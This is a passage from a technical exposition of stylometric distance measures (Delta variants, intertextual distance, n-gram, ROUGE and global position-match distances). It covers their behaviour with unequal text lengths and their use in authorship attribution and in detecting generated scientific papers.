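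Savoy's table of New Testament distances shows the same dependence. Removing Matthew and Mark lowered the distance between Acts and Luke at every list length and changed Luke's nearest neighbour, which had been Matthew. Luke shares many passages with Matthew and Mark, often almost word for word, so Matthew was close for reasons unrelated to who wrote Acts. The equivalent mistake in detection is to keep a source among the references when the questioned text quotes it at length.

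### Cosine Delta and the attempt to explain Delta

Burrows developed Delta by trial and judgement, and others then tried to explain why it works. Stein and Argamon pointed out that it is a scaled "Manhattan distance", which adds up the sizes of the differences between two texts, word by word. They also pointed out that if an author's rate for each word varies around a typical value according to a Laplace distribution, a curve with a sharp peak and long tails, then the author with the smallest Delta is also the most probable one.

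Under this reading, the original formula is inconsistent because it pairs a Laplace curve with the standard deviation, which belongs to the bell-shaped Gaussian curve. A Laplace curve should be described by its median and the average deviation from it. Stein and Argamon therefore proposed two corrections. One kept the Manhattan distance and switched to medians, and the other kept the z-scores and used the straight-line distance, which squares the differences. A third variant, later known as rotated Delta, accounted for words whose rates rise and fall together, which the original formula wrongly treats as independent. Argamon published a fuller analysis in 2008.

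Evert, Proisl and colleagues observed that none of the proposed corrections had brought a major improvement, and examined how standardisation and vector normalisation affect the grouping of texts. Their later experiments used 75 novels in each of English, German and French, three by each of 25 authors. A clustering program sorted the novels into 25 groups, and the researchers scored how well the groups matched the authors, with 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random one. Squaring the differences gave worse results than Burrows's original formula, although the word rates followed a Gaussian curve. The rotated variant also did worse than the theory predicted.

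The winner was cosine Delta, which Peter Smith and W. Aldridge had proposed in 2011. It starts from the same z-scores and treats each text's list of z-scores as an arrow in a space with one dimension per word. The distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

> cosine Delta = 1 − Σ z(A) z(B) / (length of A's arrow × length of B's arrow)

The length of an arrow is the square root of the sum of its squared z-scores. Cosine Delta is 0 when the arrows point in the same direction, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions.

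Suppose text C has z-scores of +1, +0.5 and −1 for "the", "of" and "but", and text D has +2, +1 and −2. D differs from usual usage in the same way as C, but twice as strongly. Burrows's Delta between them is 0.83, while cosine Delta is 0 because the arrows point the same way. For texts A and B in the earlier table, multiplying the two z-scores for each word gives −1, 0 and −2, which add up to −3. The arrows have lengths of 1.41 and 2.29, which multiply to 3.24, so cosine Delta is 1 + 3/3.24, or 1.93. This is close to the maximum because A uses "the" more than usual and "but" less, while B does the opposite.

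On the English novels, cosine Delta scored above 0.9 over a wide range of list lengths. It reached its best level at about 2,000 words and stayed there, while the original Delta declined on long lists. The researchers suspected that vector normalisation, which scales every vector to length 1, made the difference. When they applied it to the other variants, Burrows's Delta became about as good as cosine Delta. The straight-line version became equivalent to cosine Delta, because the squared straight-line distance between vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine.

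Normalisation might help because it reduces the effect of outliers, the few words that one text uses at an extreme rate. Alternatively, an author's style might lie in which words the author overuses and underuses, with the size of each deviation being mostly noise. To test the first explanation, the researchers cut every z-score above 2 down to 2 and raised every z-score below −2 to −2. The grouping improved, though less than with normalisation. To test the second, they changed z-scores above 0.43 to +1, those below −0.43 to −1, and the rest to 0, which puts about a third of normally distributed scores in each class. The results were almost as good as with normalisation. Even a variant that raises differences to the fourth power, which makes it very sensitive to outliers, scored above 0.9.

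The second explanation fits these results better. It is nearly enough to identify a writer to know which of hundreds of words they use more or less than most writers do, such as "but" more and "upon" less. The experiments used only 75 novels per language, and the team could not find a suitable significance test for the differences between measures, but the same pattern appeared in all three languages.

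Cosine Delta is more sensitive than Burrows's Delta to changes in the collection because it multiplies z-scores instead of subtracting them, so the mean word frequencies don't cancel. For example, if "of" is slightly more frequent than average in both texts, it reduces the distance between them. But if new texts raise the average to between the two texts' rates, "of" increases the distance.

### Rank-turbulence Delta

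A variant from April 2026 goes a step further and uses only the order of the words. Pronin and Kazartsev (2026), in *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics*, reasoned that the relative prominence of words may be more stable than their exact rates, especially in mixed or small collections. In the main version, the analyst divides each word's rate by its standard deviation, without subtracting the mean, and ranks the words of each text by the result. A word with rank r in one text and rank s in the other then contributes this much:

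> |1/r^α − 1/s^α|^(1/(α + 1))

The analyst adds up the contributions and divides by the total that two texts with no words in common would produce, so the distance lies between 0 and 1.

The analyst chooses α, which sets how much the most frequent words dominate the distance. When α is 1, a word that moves from first to second place contributes ten times as much as one that moves from 100th to 200th, but when α is 1/12, it contributes only 1.4 times as much. Pronin and Kazartsev got the best groupings with low values of α, which suggests that words in the middle of the frequency list are important for distinguishing styles.

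Ranking discards the sizes of the values, as the three words from the worked example show. Dividing the rates by the standard deviations gives 12, 7.5 and 4 for text A, and 10, 8 and 7 for text B. The order is "the", "of", "but" in both, so the rank-turbulence distance is 0, although Burrows's Delta is 1.83. If the means are subtracted first, A's order stays the same but B's is reversed, so the distance is above 0. Real lists have hundreds of words and their rankings never match completely, but the example shows why the analyst has to state whether the means were subtracted.

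Pronin and Kazartsev tested the measure on the same three sets of 75 novels and on 639 Russian literary works by 89 authors, written between the eighteenth and twenty-first centuries. They left out one Russian work at a time and attributed it to the author of its nearest neighbour. Rank-turbulence Delta and cosine Delta did best and remained stable with lists of 500 to 2,000 words. A second new measure, Jensen–Shannon Delta, treats each text's adjusted word rates as probabilities and compares each text with a blend of the two. It matched or beat Burrows's Delta.

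Rank-turbulence Delta was only about as accurate as cosine Delta, so accuracy alone is no reason to switch. It remained accurate even on raw word rates, which generally work badly for attribution, so it may suit an analyst who has no good collection of texts for calculating standard deviations. Like the Labbés' distance, it ranges from 0 to 1, but it has not been calibrated as theirs has, and nobody has yet established what a value such as 0.3 implies about authorship.

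### Tracing a distance to single words

Every distance in this section is a sum over words, so an analyst can list how much each word contributes. For the 1-gram distance, a word's contribution is the difference between its two counts divided by the combined length. For Burrows's Delta, it is the difference between the two z-scores divided by the number of words in the list. Pronin and Kazartsev worked out a word's contribution for the other variants.

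In cosine Delta, a word can also reduce the distance if both texts use it more than average or both use it less, because the product of the z-scores is then positive. If one text is above average and the other below, the word increases the distance. This table shows how much each of the three words contributes to the difference between texts A and B. For cosine Delta, the contributions are shares of the amount by which the distance exceeds 1.

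| | the | of | but |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1-gram distance** | 67% | 13% | 20% |
| **Burrows's Delta** | 36% | 9% | 55% |
| **Cosine Delta** | 33% | 0% | 67% |

The 1-gram distance between A and B comes mainly from "the", while both Delta distances come mainly from "but". The word "of" adds nothing to cosine Delta because text A uses it at exactly the average rate.

Pronin and Kazartsev applied the breakdown to Dostoevsky and Tolstoy. They averaged the z-scores of each author's works and listed the words that contributed most to the distance between the two. Sequences of three to five words were easier to interpret than single words. Tolstoy's characteristic phrases include the Russian for "years ago" and "in a frame of mind", while Dostoevsky's often contain "somehow" or "some sort of".

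They then checked whether the top 30 single words depended on the settings. When they changed the length of the full word list from 3,000 to 2,800 or 3,200, between 26 and 29 of the 30 stayed the same, depending on the measure. They also found that removing the top words reduced the distance between the two authors, but for Burrows's Delta it must, because removing the largest values from an average always lowers it. The stability of the top 30 is better evidence that the words reflect a real difference between the authors.

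In detection, the breakdown is most useful for finding causes of a distance other than machine generation. Among Molière's best-known plays, *Le Misanthrope* is furthest from *Le Bourgeois gentilhomme* and *Le Malade imaginaire*, at 0.239 from each. Labbé and Labbé attribute this partly to the difference between verse and prose and partly to the mock Turkish and mock Latin in the two prose plays. A list of contributions would show how much each invented word adds to the distance. If the words that separate a suspicious paper from the human references are fragments such as "distribu" and "tion", the cause is a faulty PDF conversion. If they are "enzyme" and "protein", the references are probably on the wrong subject.

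## Comparing texts of unequal length

The 1-gram distance uses word counts, which grow with text length. If a 2,000-word essay contains "but" ten times and a 10,000-word essay contains it 50 times, the word occurs at the same rate in both, but the counts differ by 40. Labbé and Labbé corrected for this with simple arithmetic, but their correction does not remove the chance variation in short texts, which can be large enough to give a questioned text the wrong nearest neighbour.

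### Scaling the longer text

In *La distance intertextuelle*, Labbé and Labbé (2003) give the example of the speeches with which Quebec's governments opened parliament, which range from 1,006 to 12,828 words. Even if the shortest speech were an exact excerpt from the longest, 11,822 words would have no match, and dividing that number by the combined length of the two speeches would give a distance of 0.85. Distances calculated this way mostly sort texts by size, with poems in one group, plays in another and novels in a third.

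The solution is to multiply every count in the longer text by the ratio of the two lengths. If A is the shorter text, with N(A) tokens, and B is the longer, with N(B), the formula becomes:

> D(A, B) = Σ |a(w) − b(w) × N(A)/N(B)| / 2N(A)

In the two-essay example, the ratio is 0.2, so the 50 occurrences of "but" become 10 and the difference disappears. The sum is divided by twice the shorter length because the scaled text is as long as the shorter one.

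Scaled counts are rarely whole numbers. A word that occurs once in the 12,828-word speech has a scaled count of 0.08, and since a speech can't use a word 0.08 times, it adds to the distance whether the short speech uses it or not. In their original version, Labbé and Labbé therefore left out words that were missing from the short text and had a scaled count below 1, and they ignored differences smaller than 0.5. The papers by Labbé and colleagues and Fahrenberg and colleagues give the plain formula, without these exceptions. The exceptions lower the distance, so the limits of 0.20 and 0.25, which the Labbés set using these exceptions, are somewhat too strict for the plain formula when the lengths differ.

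The exceptions also make the distance jump, because they add a threshold that the plain formula lacks. Viprey and Ledoux found a distance of 0.507 between two Maupassant stories, which had 1,647 tokens each by their count. Deleting a single "me" from one story lowered the distance to 0.451, and deleting one from the other story instead lowered it to 0.465. When the lengths are equal, every word counts. When one story is a token shorter, each word that occurs once in the other story has a scaled count of 0.9994, and it drops out if the shorter story lacks it. The fall to 0.451 means that about 340 words dropped out at once.

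### The chance variation that remains

Scaling cannot correct everything, as an artificial example shows. Suppose a program writes by drawing each word at random from a list of 100 equally likely words. All its texts come from the same source, so ideally the distance between any two would be 0.

In a 1,000-word text, each of the 100 words in the vocabulary occurs ten times on average, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or 3.15. The difference between a word's counts in two such texts has a standard deviation of 3.15 × √2, or 4.45. These differences roughly follow a bell curve around zero, so their average size is about 0.8 times the standard deviation, or 3.55. Over all 100 words they add up to about 355, and dividing by the combined length of 2,000 words gives a distance of about 0.18.

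For two 10,000-word texts, the standard deviation of each count is 9.95. By the same steps, the average difference is 11.2, the sum is about 1,120 and the distance is 0.06. The counts are ten times as large, but their chance variation is only about three times (√10) as large.

Now compare a 1,000-word text with a 10,000-word one. Scaling divides the long text's counts by ten, which also divides their standard deviation by ten, to about 1. The short text's counts still vary by 3.15. The difference has a standard deviation of √(3.15² + 1²), or 3.30, and an average size of 2.63, so the distance is 263/2,000, or about 0.13. All three results follow from one formula:

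> expected distance ≈ 3.97 × √(1/N(A) + 1/N(B))

| Length of questioned text | Distance to a text of the same length | Distance to a 10,000-word text |
|---|---|---|
| **500 words** | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| **1,000 words** | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| **3,000 words** | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| **10,000 words** | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Every distance in the table is due to chance alone. Lengthening the reference text reduces the distance only up to a point. Even with an infinitely long reference, a 1,000-word text would be about 0.13 away, because of random variation in the shorter text.

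A nearest-neighbour rule therefore favours long reference texts. Suppose a second program uses the same 100 words but draws half of them a fifth more often and the other half a fifth less often. With unlimited text, the two programs would be 0.10 apart. An analyst compares a 1,000-word text from the first program with 1,000-word samples from that program and 10,000-word samples from the second. On average, the text is 0.18 from the first program's samples and 0.16 from the second's, so the rule tends to pick the wrong program. At these lengths, it does so unless the distance with unlimited text is at least about 0.14.

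Unequal lengths can easily bias the classification in practice. If the human references are full-length papers and the machine samples are short, a machine-written text may be classified as human. Reversing the lengths produces false positives.

Chance matters more in real texts because most types are rare. If two writers both use a certain word once in 10,000 words, then in 1,000 words from each it will usually occur in neither and hardly ever in both, so when it does occur it nearly always counts as a difference. Labbé and Labbé measured the effect of rare words on 50 extracts of French prose, each 8,100 to 9,200 words long. Types that occurred at most four times in the whole collection made up 18% of the text but 41% of the total distance, while types that occurred at least 1,000 times made up 17% of the text and 5% of the distance. Rare words make up a smaller share of longer texts, so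 long texts are naturally closer to each other than short ones.

Viprey and Ledoux treated the effect of length as a basic flaw. They plotted the distances between pairs of plays by Corneille and Molière, 2,114 pairs by their count, and the distance fell as the plays got longer. The annotator who defended the Labbés pointed out that no number of plays makes exactly 2,114 pairs, and called the effect of length slight. The two sides may disagree less than it seems, since most of these plays have thousands of words and chance has much less influence at that length.

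Burrows's Delta compares rates, so it needs no scaling, but rates also vary by chance, especially in short texts. In the earlier worked example, "but" had a mean rate of 0.5% and a standard deviation of 0.1 points between texts. In a 1,000-word text, chance alone would make that rate vary by about 0.22 points, so an average writer could easily get a z-score of +2 or −2. In a 10,000-word text, the chance variation is about 0.07 points.

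### Minimum lengths

Labbé and Labbé wrote in 2001 that they had never applied their distance to texts of fewer than 1,000 tokens. This excluded a 732-token fragment of a lost Molière play. They also warned against length ratios "under 1/10", and in 2003 they gave 1 to 10 as the maximum. In their 2013 article on fake papers, however, they wrote that the ratio of the shortest text to the longest must be "less than 0.1". Read literally, this would allow only the comparisons they had earlier ruled out, such as a 1,000-word text with a 20,000-word one. It must be a slip for "more than 0.1". Viprey and Ledoux also understood the rule to mean that the longer text may be at most ten times as long.

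These are outer limits, and the distance becomes less reliable well before a text reaches them. In the 50 extracts, the fractions of words left over from scaling made up 1.3% of the total distance. In texts of about 1,000 to 3,000 words, they can exceed 1.5%. This is one reason for caution below 3,000 words, and the chance variation in the table above is a stronger one. Labbé and Labbé noted in 2007 that they had calibrated their distance scale on texts of 3,500 to 20,000 tokens, so the limits of 0.20 and 0.25 do not strictly apply to shorter texts.

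To test the effect of unequal lengths, Labbé and Labbé merged extracts and compared the merged text with the remaining ones. If length had no effect, the merged text's distance from any other text would be the average of its parts' distances. This was nearly true for two similar extracts from a novel by Marivaux, but for two less similar extracts from Jules Verne's *From the Earth to the Moon*, the average was nearly 3% too high. The gap grew as they merged more extracts, and it was consistently above 5% once the merged text was more than five times as long as the others.

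They concluded that a distance between texts of quite different lengths has a margin of about 5% either way. A value of 0.200 is then indistinguishable from 0.190 or 0.210, so a text just inside the 0.20 limit should not count as a sure attribution. The margin comes from texts of more than 8,000 words and is probably too narrow for shorter ones.

In experiments published in 2015, Eder used Burrows's Delta to look for the minimum sample length for reliable attribution. It was about 5,000 words for novels in English, German, Polish and Hungarian, and about 2,500 words for Latin prose. In *Short Samples in Authorship Attribution* (2017), Eder worked out the minimum for each novel separately. One test compared samples of different lengths from Henry James's *The Ambassadors* with 100 English novels, using lists of 100 to 1,000 frequent words. Samples of fewer than 2,000 words were enough to identify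 James. The results for George Eliot's *Felix Holt* were less clear, and for some books accuracy never levelled off, even with very long samples.

According to the summary on OpenMethods (2017), a site about digital methods in the humanities, 2,000 words are enough in many cases, but other texts need far more. An analyst cannot tell in advance whether 2,000 words will be enough for an anonymous text. Researchers often test detectors of language-model text on essays of 100 to 550 words, which are shorter than any of these minimums.

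Eder also found that shorter word lists need longer samples, which qualifies the advice to use short lists for short texts. The rate of any one rarer word in a short text depends mostly on chance, but several hundred such words together can still help identify the author. The analyst can choose a list length by testing several on texts of known origin, cut to the length of the questioned text.

Length can also affect a generator's output in ways unrelated to chance. In the 2013 article, the papers of Ike Antkare, the invented author, have about 1,600 tokens each, and the distances between them centre on 0.2. For SCIgen papers of about 3,000 tokens, the distances centre on 0.38. Chance alone would push the shorter papers further apart. SCIgen's stock phrases may fill a larger share of a short paper than of a long one, but these figures are not enough to confirm this, and the two sets may differ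 in other ways. An analyst who set a limit of 0.25 for SCIgen's output from the Antkare papers alone would miss most of the longer papers.

### Cutting texts to equal length

The simplest way to make all comparisons equivalent is to truncate every text to the length of the shortest. In the artificial case, every pair from the same source would then be about 0.18 apart, and long references would lose their advantage. However, cutting a 10,000-word paper to 1,000 words discards nine tenths of it and leaves the abstract and introduction, where authors rely on set phrases more than elsewhere. If even one text is very short, the analyst also has to cut all the others to that length.

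Dividing the longer text into equal chunks uses all of it. Thomas Merriam, who worked on Shakespeare's plays, proposed taking slices as long as the shortest text in the comparison. Labbé and Labbé called the early results promising, but noted that a reliable figure needs many different slices and that Merriam had so far used only one per text. Shorter chunks provide more samples but differ more by chance. A 10,000-word paper yields ten chunks of 1,000 words, with a chance distance of 0.18 between them in the artificial case, or three chunks of 3,000 words, with a distance of 0.10. Chunks of one paper are also not independent texts, since they share an author and a subject.

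Merriam's slices are continuous passages. In the 2015 experiments, Eder tried both passages and words drawn at random from the whole text, and identified authors much better with the random words. This is probably because a passage's word frequencies depend heavily on its topic, while words drawn from a whole book average out its topics. But a questioned text of 1,000 words is itself a single passage, so it is fairer to compare it with passages from the reference texts.

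Michele Cortelazzo, Paolo Nadalutti and Arjuna Tuzzi published a revised version of the Labbés' distance in 2013. It developed from an iterative version that Cortelazzo and Tuzzi (2012) had described in *Una versione iterativa della distanza intertestuale applicata a un corpus di opere*. A program takes a chunk of fixed length from each text, calculates the 1-gram distance between the chunks, and repeats this many times with new chunks. The revised distance is the average of these distances.

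Averaging makes the distance steadier but does not reduce the part due to chance. In the artificial case, one pair of 1,000-word chunks might be 0.17 apart and another 0.19, and the average of 200 pairs would be very close to 0.18, not to 0. The analyst can therefore compare the revised distance only with other distances from chunks of the same size, and the Labbés' limits do not apply unless the analyst recalibrates them.

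Cortelazzo and Tuzzi (in *Testi, corpora, confronti interlinguistici*, edited by Palumbo, 2017) used the revised distance to investigate who wrote the best-selling Italian novels published under the pseudonym Elena Ferrante. They compared Ferrante's seven novels with 39 others by ten writers from the same region, Campania. For each Ferrante novel, the eight nearest books were all by Ferrante or by one writer, Domenico Starnone. Six of Starnone's ten books were closer to a Ferrante novel than to anything else by Starnone. Since a journalist's financial investigation had pointed to Starnone's wife, the translator Anita Raja, Cortelazzo and Tuzzi suggested that at least two people had worked together on the novels.

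Newspaper articles provide much less text to sample from than novels do. In *Distanza intertestuale e lingua fonte*, another chapter of the same volume, Ondelli and Nadalutti asked whether the revised distance can separate articles translated into Italian from articles written in Italian. They used chunks of 3,500 tokens and 200 samples per comparison. Because their articles averaged only about 1,000 tokens, they had to merge them into 30 large texts of each kind.

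The average distance was 0.529 among the translated texts, 0.523 among the Italian ones and 0.536 between the two groups. The average between the groups is only 0.007 and 0.013 above the averages within them, while the distances between individual samples had a standard deviation of 0.007 to 0.009. Gaps this small became clear only because the researchers averaged so many samples. A tree based on these averages separated the two groups completely. But the result applies to merged texts and does not show whether a particular article is a translation, which is what an editor with a single suspicious paper needs to know.

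Length may still affect the results after such corrections. In *Distance measures for exploring pairs of novels in a large corpus*, Tuzzi (2020) compared three distances on Italian novels, using regression to estimate the separate effect of each factor. Authorship had the strongest effect, but the novels' length also had an effect.

In detection, the analyst can often avoid the problem by generating machine samples of the right length. Fahrenberg and colleagues did not do this in their first experiment, where the generated papers had 1,500 to 2,200 words and the genuine ones 3,000 to 11,000. Chance pushes short texts apart, so it cannot explain why the generated papers were close to each other, but the difference in length may explain part of their distance from the genuine papers. In the second experiment, the researchers controlled the length of both generators' output and removed three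 arXiv documents of more than 20,000 words. The SCIgen papers had 2,700 to 12,000 words, the Markov chain papers 4,000 to 10,000, and the arXiv papers 1,400 to 15,000.

### Longer sequences need longer texts

Any particular sequence of words is rarer than the words in it, so chance affects n-grams more than single words. In Tony Blair's speeches, "people" occurs about six times per thousand words, but "of people" occurs only 633 times in 1.5 million words and "majority of people" only 69 times. An extract would need almost 15,000 words to contain "of people" six times, and about 134,000 to contain "majority of people" six times.

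The program with 100 equally likely words can produce 10,000 different 2-grams, so each occurs on average only 0.1 times in a 1,000-word text. Two texts of that length from the program share few 2-grams, and their 2-gram distance is about 0.91, compared with 0.18 for single words. With 10,000 words each, the 2-gram distance falls to 0.52, but the 3-gram distance is still 0.99.

At a distance of 0.91, a text from another source can hardly be any further away. Real writing is less extreme because people and programs repeat phrases, but it shows the same tendency. When Labbé and colleagues measured the overlap of two- and three-word sequences between generated and genuine papers, the texts still formed the correct groups. But the distances between the groups were so much higher than with single words that the researchers found the groups harder to tell apart.

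An analyst can scale the counts of fixed-length n-grams by the ratio of the texts' lengths, as with single words. Scaling does not work when each position in one text must be paired with exactly one position in the other, so the global distance of Fahrenberg and colleagues allows several sequences in one text to match the same sequence in the other.

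## Matching longer sequences of words

Unlike the 1-gram distance and Burrows's Delta, distances that match sequences of words take word order into account. They differ mainly in how long a sequence has to be before it counts, and in how they treat a sequence when one word in it differs.

### N-gram distances

The n-gram distance uses the formula for the 1-gram distance but counts n-grams in place of single words. A text of N tokens contains N − n + 1 n-grams, so for two texts of equal length the formula is:

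> Dₙ(A, B) = Σ |a(g) − b(g)| / 2(N − n + 1)

Here a(g) and b(g) are the counts of the n-gram g in the two texts. The distance between "man bites dog" and "dog bites man" is 0 for single words and 1 for 2-grams.

Changing one word changes every n-gram that contains it. If an editor replaces one word in ten, at random places in a long text, the 1-gram distance from the original is at most 0.10. A 3-gram stays the same only if all three of its words do, which happens 73% of the time (0.9³), so the 3-gram distance is about 0.27, and the 5-gram distance is about 0.41. Longer n-grams are therefore good for detecting differences in phrasing but poor for recognising a lightly edited text. Nguyen and Labbé match the grammatical structure of sentences partly for this reason.

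The right n depends on the generator. The Markov chain program that Fahrenberg and colleagues used chooses each word based on the previous three, so every 4-gram it writes occurs in its training papers, while a genuine new paper contains many 4-grams that do not. An analyst who had the training papers could recognise the program's output from its 4-grams alone. At n = 10 the same analyst would find far fewer matches, because the program often switches between source passages.

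BLEU, a common score for machine translation, combines n-grams of one to four words rather than using a single length. Analysts can also compute Delta from trigram rates instead of word rates, as some detection experiments do.

### ROUGE scores

Chin-Yew Lin and colleagues developed the ROUGE scores in the early 2000s to grade computer-written summaries by comparing them with summaries written by people. ROUGE-N counts the n-grams that two texts share, using each occurrence at most once, and divides by the number of n-grams in one of the texts. An F-score combines the results of dividing by each text's count. It equals twice the number of shared n-grams divided by the total number of n-grams in both texts.

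All three words of "the lazy fox" occur in "the quick fox jumps over the lazy dog", but only one of its two 2-grams, "the lazy", does.

ROUGE-L measures the longest common subsequence, the longest list of words that occur in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Here it is two words long, either "the lazy" or "the fox".

| | Shared | Share of the short text | Share of the long text | F-score |
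|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ROUGE-1** | 3 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| **ROUGE-2** | 1 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| **ROUGE-L** | 2 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.36 |

These are similarities, so an analyst who needs a distance subtracts them from 1. When two texts are equally long, the three ROUGE-N columns are equal, and each score is exactly 1 minus the n-gram distance. When the lengths differ, the F-score has a maximum below 1. A 1,000-word text and a 10,000-word text cannot score above about 0.18, even if the short one is an extract from the long one. ROUGE has no equivalent of the Labbés' scaling, which solves this problem for word counts, so the analyst has to cut the texts to similar lengths or use only the share of the short text that matches the long one.

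Because ROUGE-L allows gaps, an extra word lowers the score only slightly. "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" and the same sentence without "quick" share eight words in order, for an F-score of 0.94. Moving a large block lowers the score much more. If a student swaps the two halves of an essay, the common subsequence can follow only one of them, so the score falls to roughly 0.5, although nearly every n-gram is intact. ROUGE-L also stays well above 0 for long, unrelated texts, since both contain plenty of "the", "of" and "and" in some common order.

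### The position match

The global distance removes the need to choose n. It came out of work on checking software, which usually determines only whether a system meets its specification. In a 2022 thesis, *A Generic Approach to Quantitative Verification*, Fahrenberg gives the example of a railway crossing whose gates must close 60 seconds before the train arrives. Gates that close 58 seconds before and gates that close one second before both fail, but their distances from the specification are 2 and 59 seconds. Fahrenberg and colleagues treated a text as a very simple system that produces its words one after another.

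The calculation begins with a single position in each text. The analyst lines up word i of text A with word j of text B, then reads on in both, comparing one pair of words after another. A pair of equal words costs 0 and a pair of different words costs 1. The first pair counts in full, the next is multiplied by the discounting factor λ, the one after by λ², and so on. Past the end of either text, every pair counts as different. The total is the position match:

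> d(i, j) = δ(i, j) + λ δ(i+1, j+1) + λ² δ(i+2, j+2) + …

The symbol δ is the penalty, 0 or 1, for each pair. The weights 1, λ, λ², … add up to 1/(1 − λ), so multiplying the weighted total by 1 − λ gives a number from 0 to 1, where low values mean a close match. Discounting comes from economics, where money counts for less the later it arrives.

A run of n equal words followed only by mismatches has a position match of λⁿ. This table uses the four values of λ from Fahrenberg and colleagues' second experiment.

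| λ | One matching word | Three matching words | Ten matching words |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **0.4** | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| **0.8** | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| **0.95** | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.60 |

When λ is 0.4, a run of three matching words lowers the value almost as much as a run of ten. When λ is 0.95, a run of three lowers it only slightly, and a run of ten lowers it only to 0.60. Writers who work independently rarely share runs that long, so distances at high λ cluster near the top of the scale.

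The position match also counts words that agree after a mismatch. For example, "the quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" and "the quick white fox crawls under the high dog", compared from the first word of each, agree at five of nine positions ("the", "quick", "fox", "the", "dog"). At λ = 0.8, their position match is 0.45.

### From positions to a distance

The next step is to calculate the position match for every pair of positions. For "the lazy fox" against "the quick fox jumps over the lazy dog", with λ = 0.8, the table looks like this:

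| | the | quick | fox | jumps | over | the | lazy | dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **the** | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.64 | 1 | 1 |
| **lazy** | 1 | 0.84 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 1 |
| **fox** | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At λ = 0.8, the first pair of words has a weight of 0.2, the second 0.16 and the third 0.128, and the value is 1 minus the weights of the pairs that match. When "the" is aligned with the second "the" of the long text, the first two pairs match but "fox" is paired with "dog", so the value is 1 − 0.2 − 0.16, or 0.64. When it is aligned with the first "the", the first and third pairs match, and the value is 0.67. Aligning "lazy" with "quick" gives 0.84 because the words differ but "fox" follows both.

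Fahrenberg and colleagues considered several ways of turning such a table into one number. The first, d2, pairs each word of A with a different word of B, choosing the pairing with the smallest total. It then divides that total by the number of words and applies the factor 1 − λ. It is the natural extension of the 1-gram distance, but it works only for texts of equal length, and finding the best pairing takes a long time.

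They therefore dropped the one-to-one rule. In d3, every word of A takes its best match anywhere in B, and several words of A may choose the same place:

> d3(A, B) = (1 − λ) × Σ minⱼ d(i, j) / N(A)

The sum runs over the words of A, and minⱼ takes the smallest position match in each row of the table. In the example, the best matches for "the", "lazy" and "fox" are 0.64, 0.80 and 0.80, which average 0.75.

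The formula for d3 in the paper lacks the factor 1 − λ. The printed formula gives 3.2, 4 and 4 for the three words, and its upper limit is 5 at λ = 0.8 and 20 at λ = 0.95. Every distance that Fahrenberg and colleagues report is at most 1, so their program evidently applies the factor.

Matching from the long text to the short one gives a different average. The best matches for the long text's eight words are the lowest values in the table's columns: 0.67, 0.84, 0.80, 1, 1, 0.64, 0.80 and 1, which average 0.84. The final distance, d4, is the larger of the two averages, so "the lazy fox" is 0.84 from the longer sentence. Taking the larger average makes d4 the same in both directions, as a distance table requires.

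### What the distance measures when λ is 0

When λ is 0, only the first pair of words in each position match counts. Fahrenberg and colleagues proved that d2 then equals the 1-gram distance. Their proof uses the fact that an optimal pairing never leaves the same word unpaired in both texts, since pairing the two copies would lower the total. The unpaired words are therefore exactly the extra copies of each word in the text that uses it more, which the 1-gram distance counts.

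The theorem does not hold for d4, which their program computes and which they used in their experiments. At λ = 0, a token in A counts as matched if its type occurs anywhere in B, however rarely. So d3 is the share of A's tokens whose type is missing from B, and d4 is the larger of that share and the same share for B. For example, "the the the cat" and "the cat cat cat" have a 1-gram distance of 0.5, but their d4 is 0 because every word of each text occurs in the other.

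Fahrenberg and colleagues describe their results at λ = 0 as word matching. These values could easily be mistaken for Labbé's distance but never exceed it, because a token whose type is missing from the other text has no partner under one-to-one matching either. The largest value at λ = 0 in their first experiment was 0.58, meaning that 58% of one paper's tokens were words that the other paper never used. The 1-gram distance between the two papers was therefore at least 0.58.

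At λ = 0, d4 depends only on which words a text contains, so raising the share of "the" from 4% to 8% of the tokens does not change it. This matters for detection because the frequency of ordinary words often reveals generated text. The distance still suits SCIgen, whose small vocabulary leaves many of a genuine paper's words without a match. Because d4 at λ = 0 is a cruder word measure than Labbé's distance, an improvement from λ = 0 to λ = 0.95 does not show how the global distance would compare with Labbé's.

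### Running time, length and missing words

The best known algorithm for d2 takes time proportional to the cube of the text length, which is on the order of a trillion steps for two 10,000-word papers. A program can fill the table of position matches in only 100 million steps, working up from the last row, because each entry equals the cost of its own pair plus λ times the entry one row down and one column to the right.

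Fahrenberg and colleagues' program took less than a second per pair of texts on a three-year-old laptop and accepted texts of up to 15,000 words. Their second experiment, which compared all 19,306 pairs of 197 papers, took about four hours for each value of λ.

Text length still affects the distance. In text from the program that draws at random from 100 equally likely words, a particular 2-gram has a 63% chance of appearing in 10,000 words and a 10% chance of appearing in 1,000. Words in a short text are therefore much more likely to have good matches in a long text than the reverse, so d3 would make long references look close.

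Using the larger of the two directional distances largely cancels this advantage, because the larger distance nearly always comes from searching the short text for the long text's phrases. However, a short text then has a large distance to every other text.

A text's distance from an identical copy is above 0, especially if the text is very short, because matches that start near the end have few words left to cover. At λ = 0.8, "Man bites dog" is 0.65 from its copy. At λ = 0.95, the distance is 0.19 for a 100-word paragraph and only 0.006 for a 3,000-word paper.

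Fahrenberg and colleagues acknowledge another weakness of the position match, which is that it cannot handle a missing word. Starting from the first word, "the quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" and "the brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" match only on "the", because every later word is one place out of step. The position match at λ = 0.8 is 0.80. If "quick" is replaced with "slow" instead of deleted, the later words stay aligned and the value is 0.29.

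The damage to the whole distance is smaller than this suggests, because each word looks for its own best match. "Brown" in one sentence finds "brown" in the other, and from there on everything agrees. Only the words just before the gap suffer. Working through all the positions at λ = 0.8 gives these distances from the original sentence:

| Second text | d4 |
|---|---|
| **An identical copy** | 0.38 |
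| **"slow" in place of "quick"** | 0.42 |
| **"quick" left out** | 0.48 |

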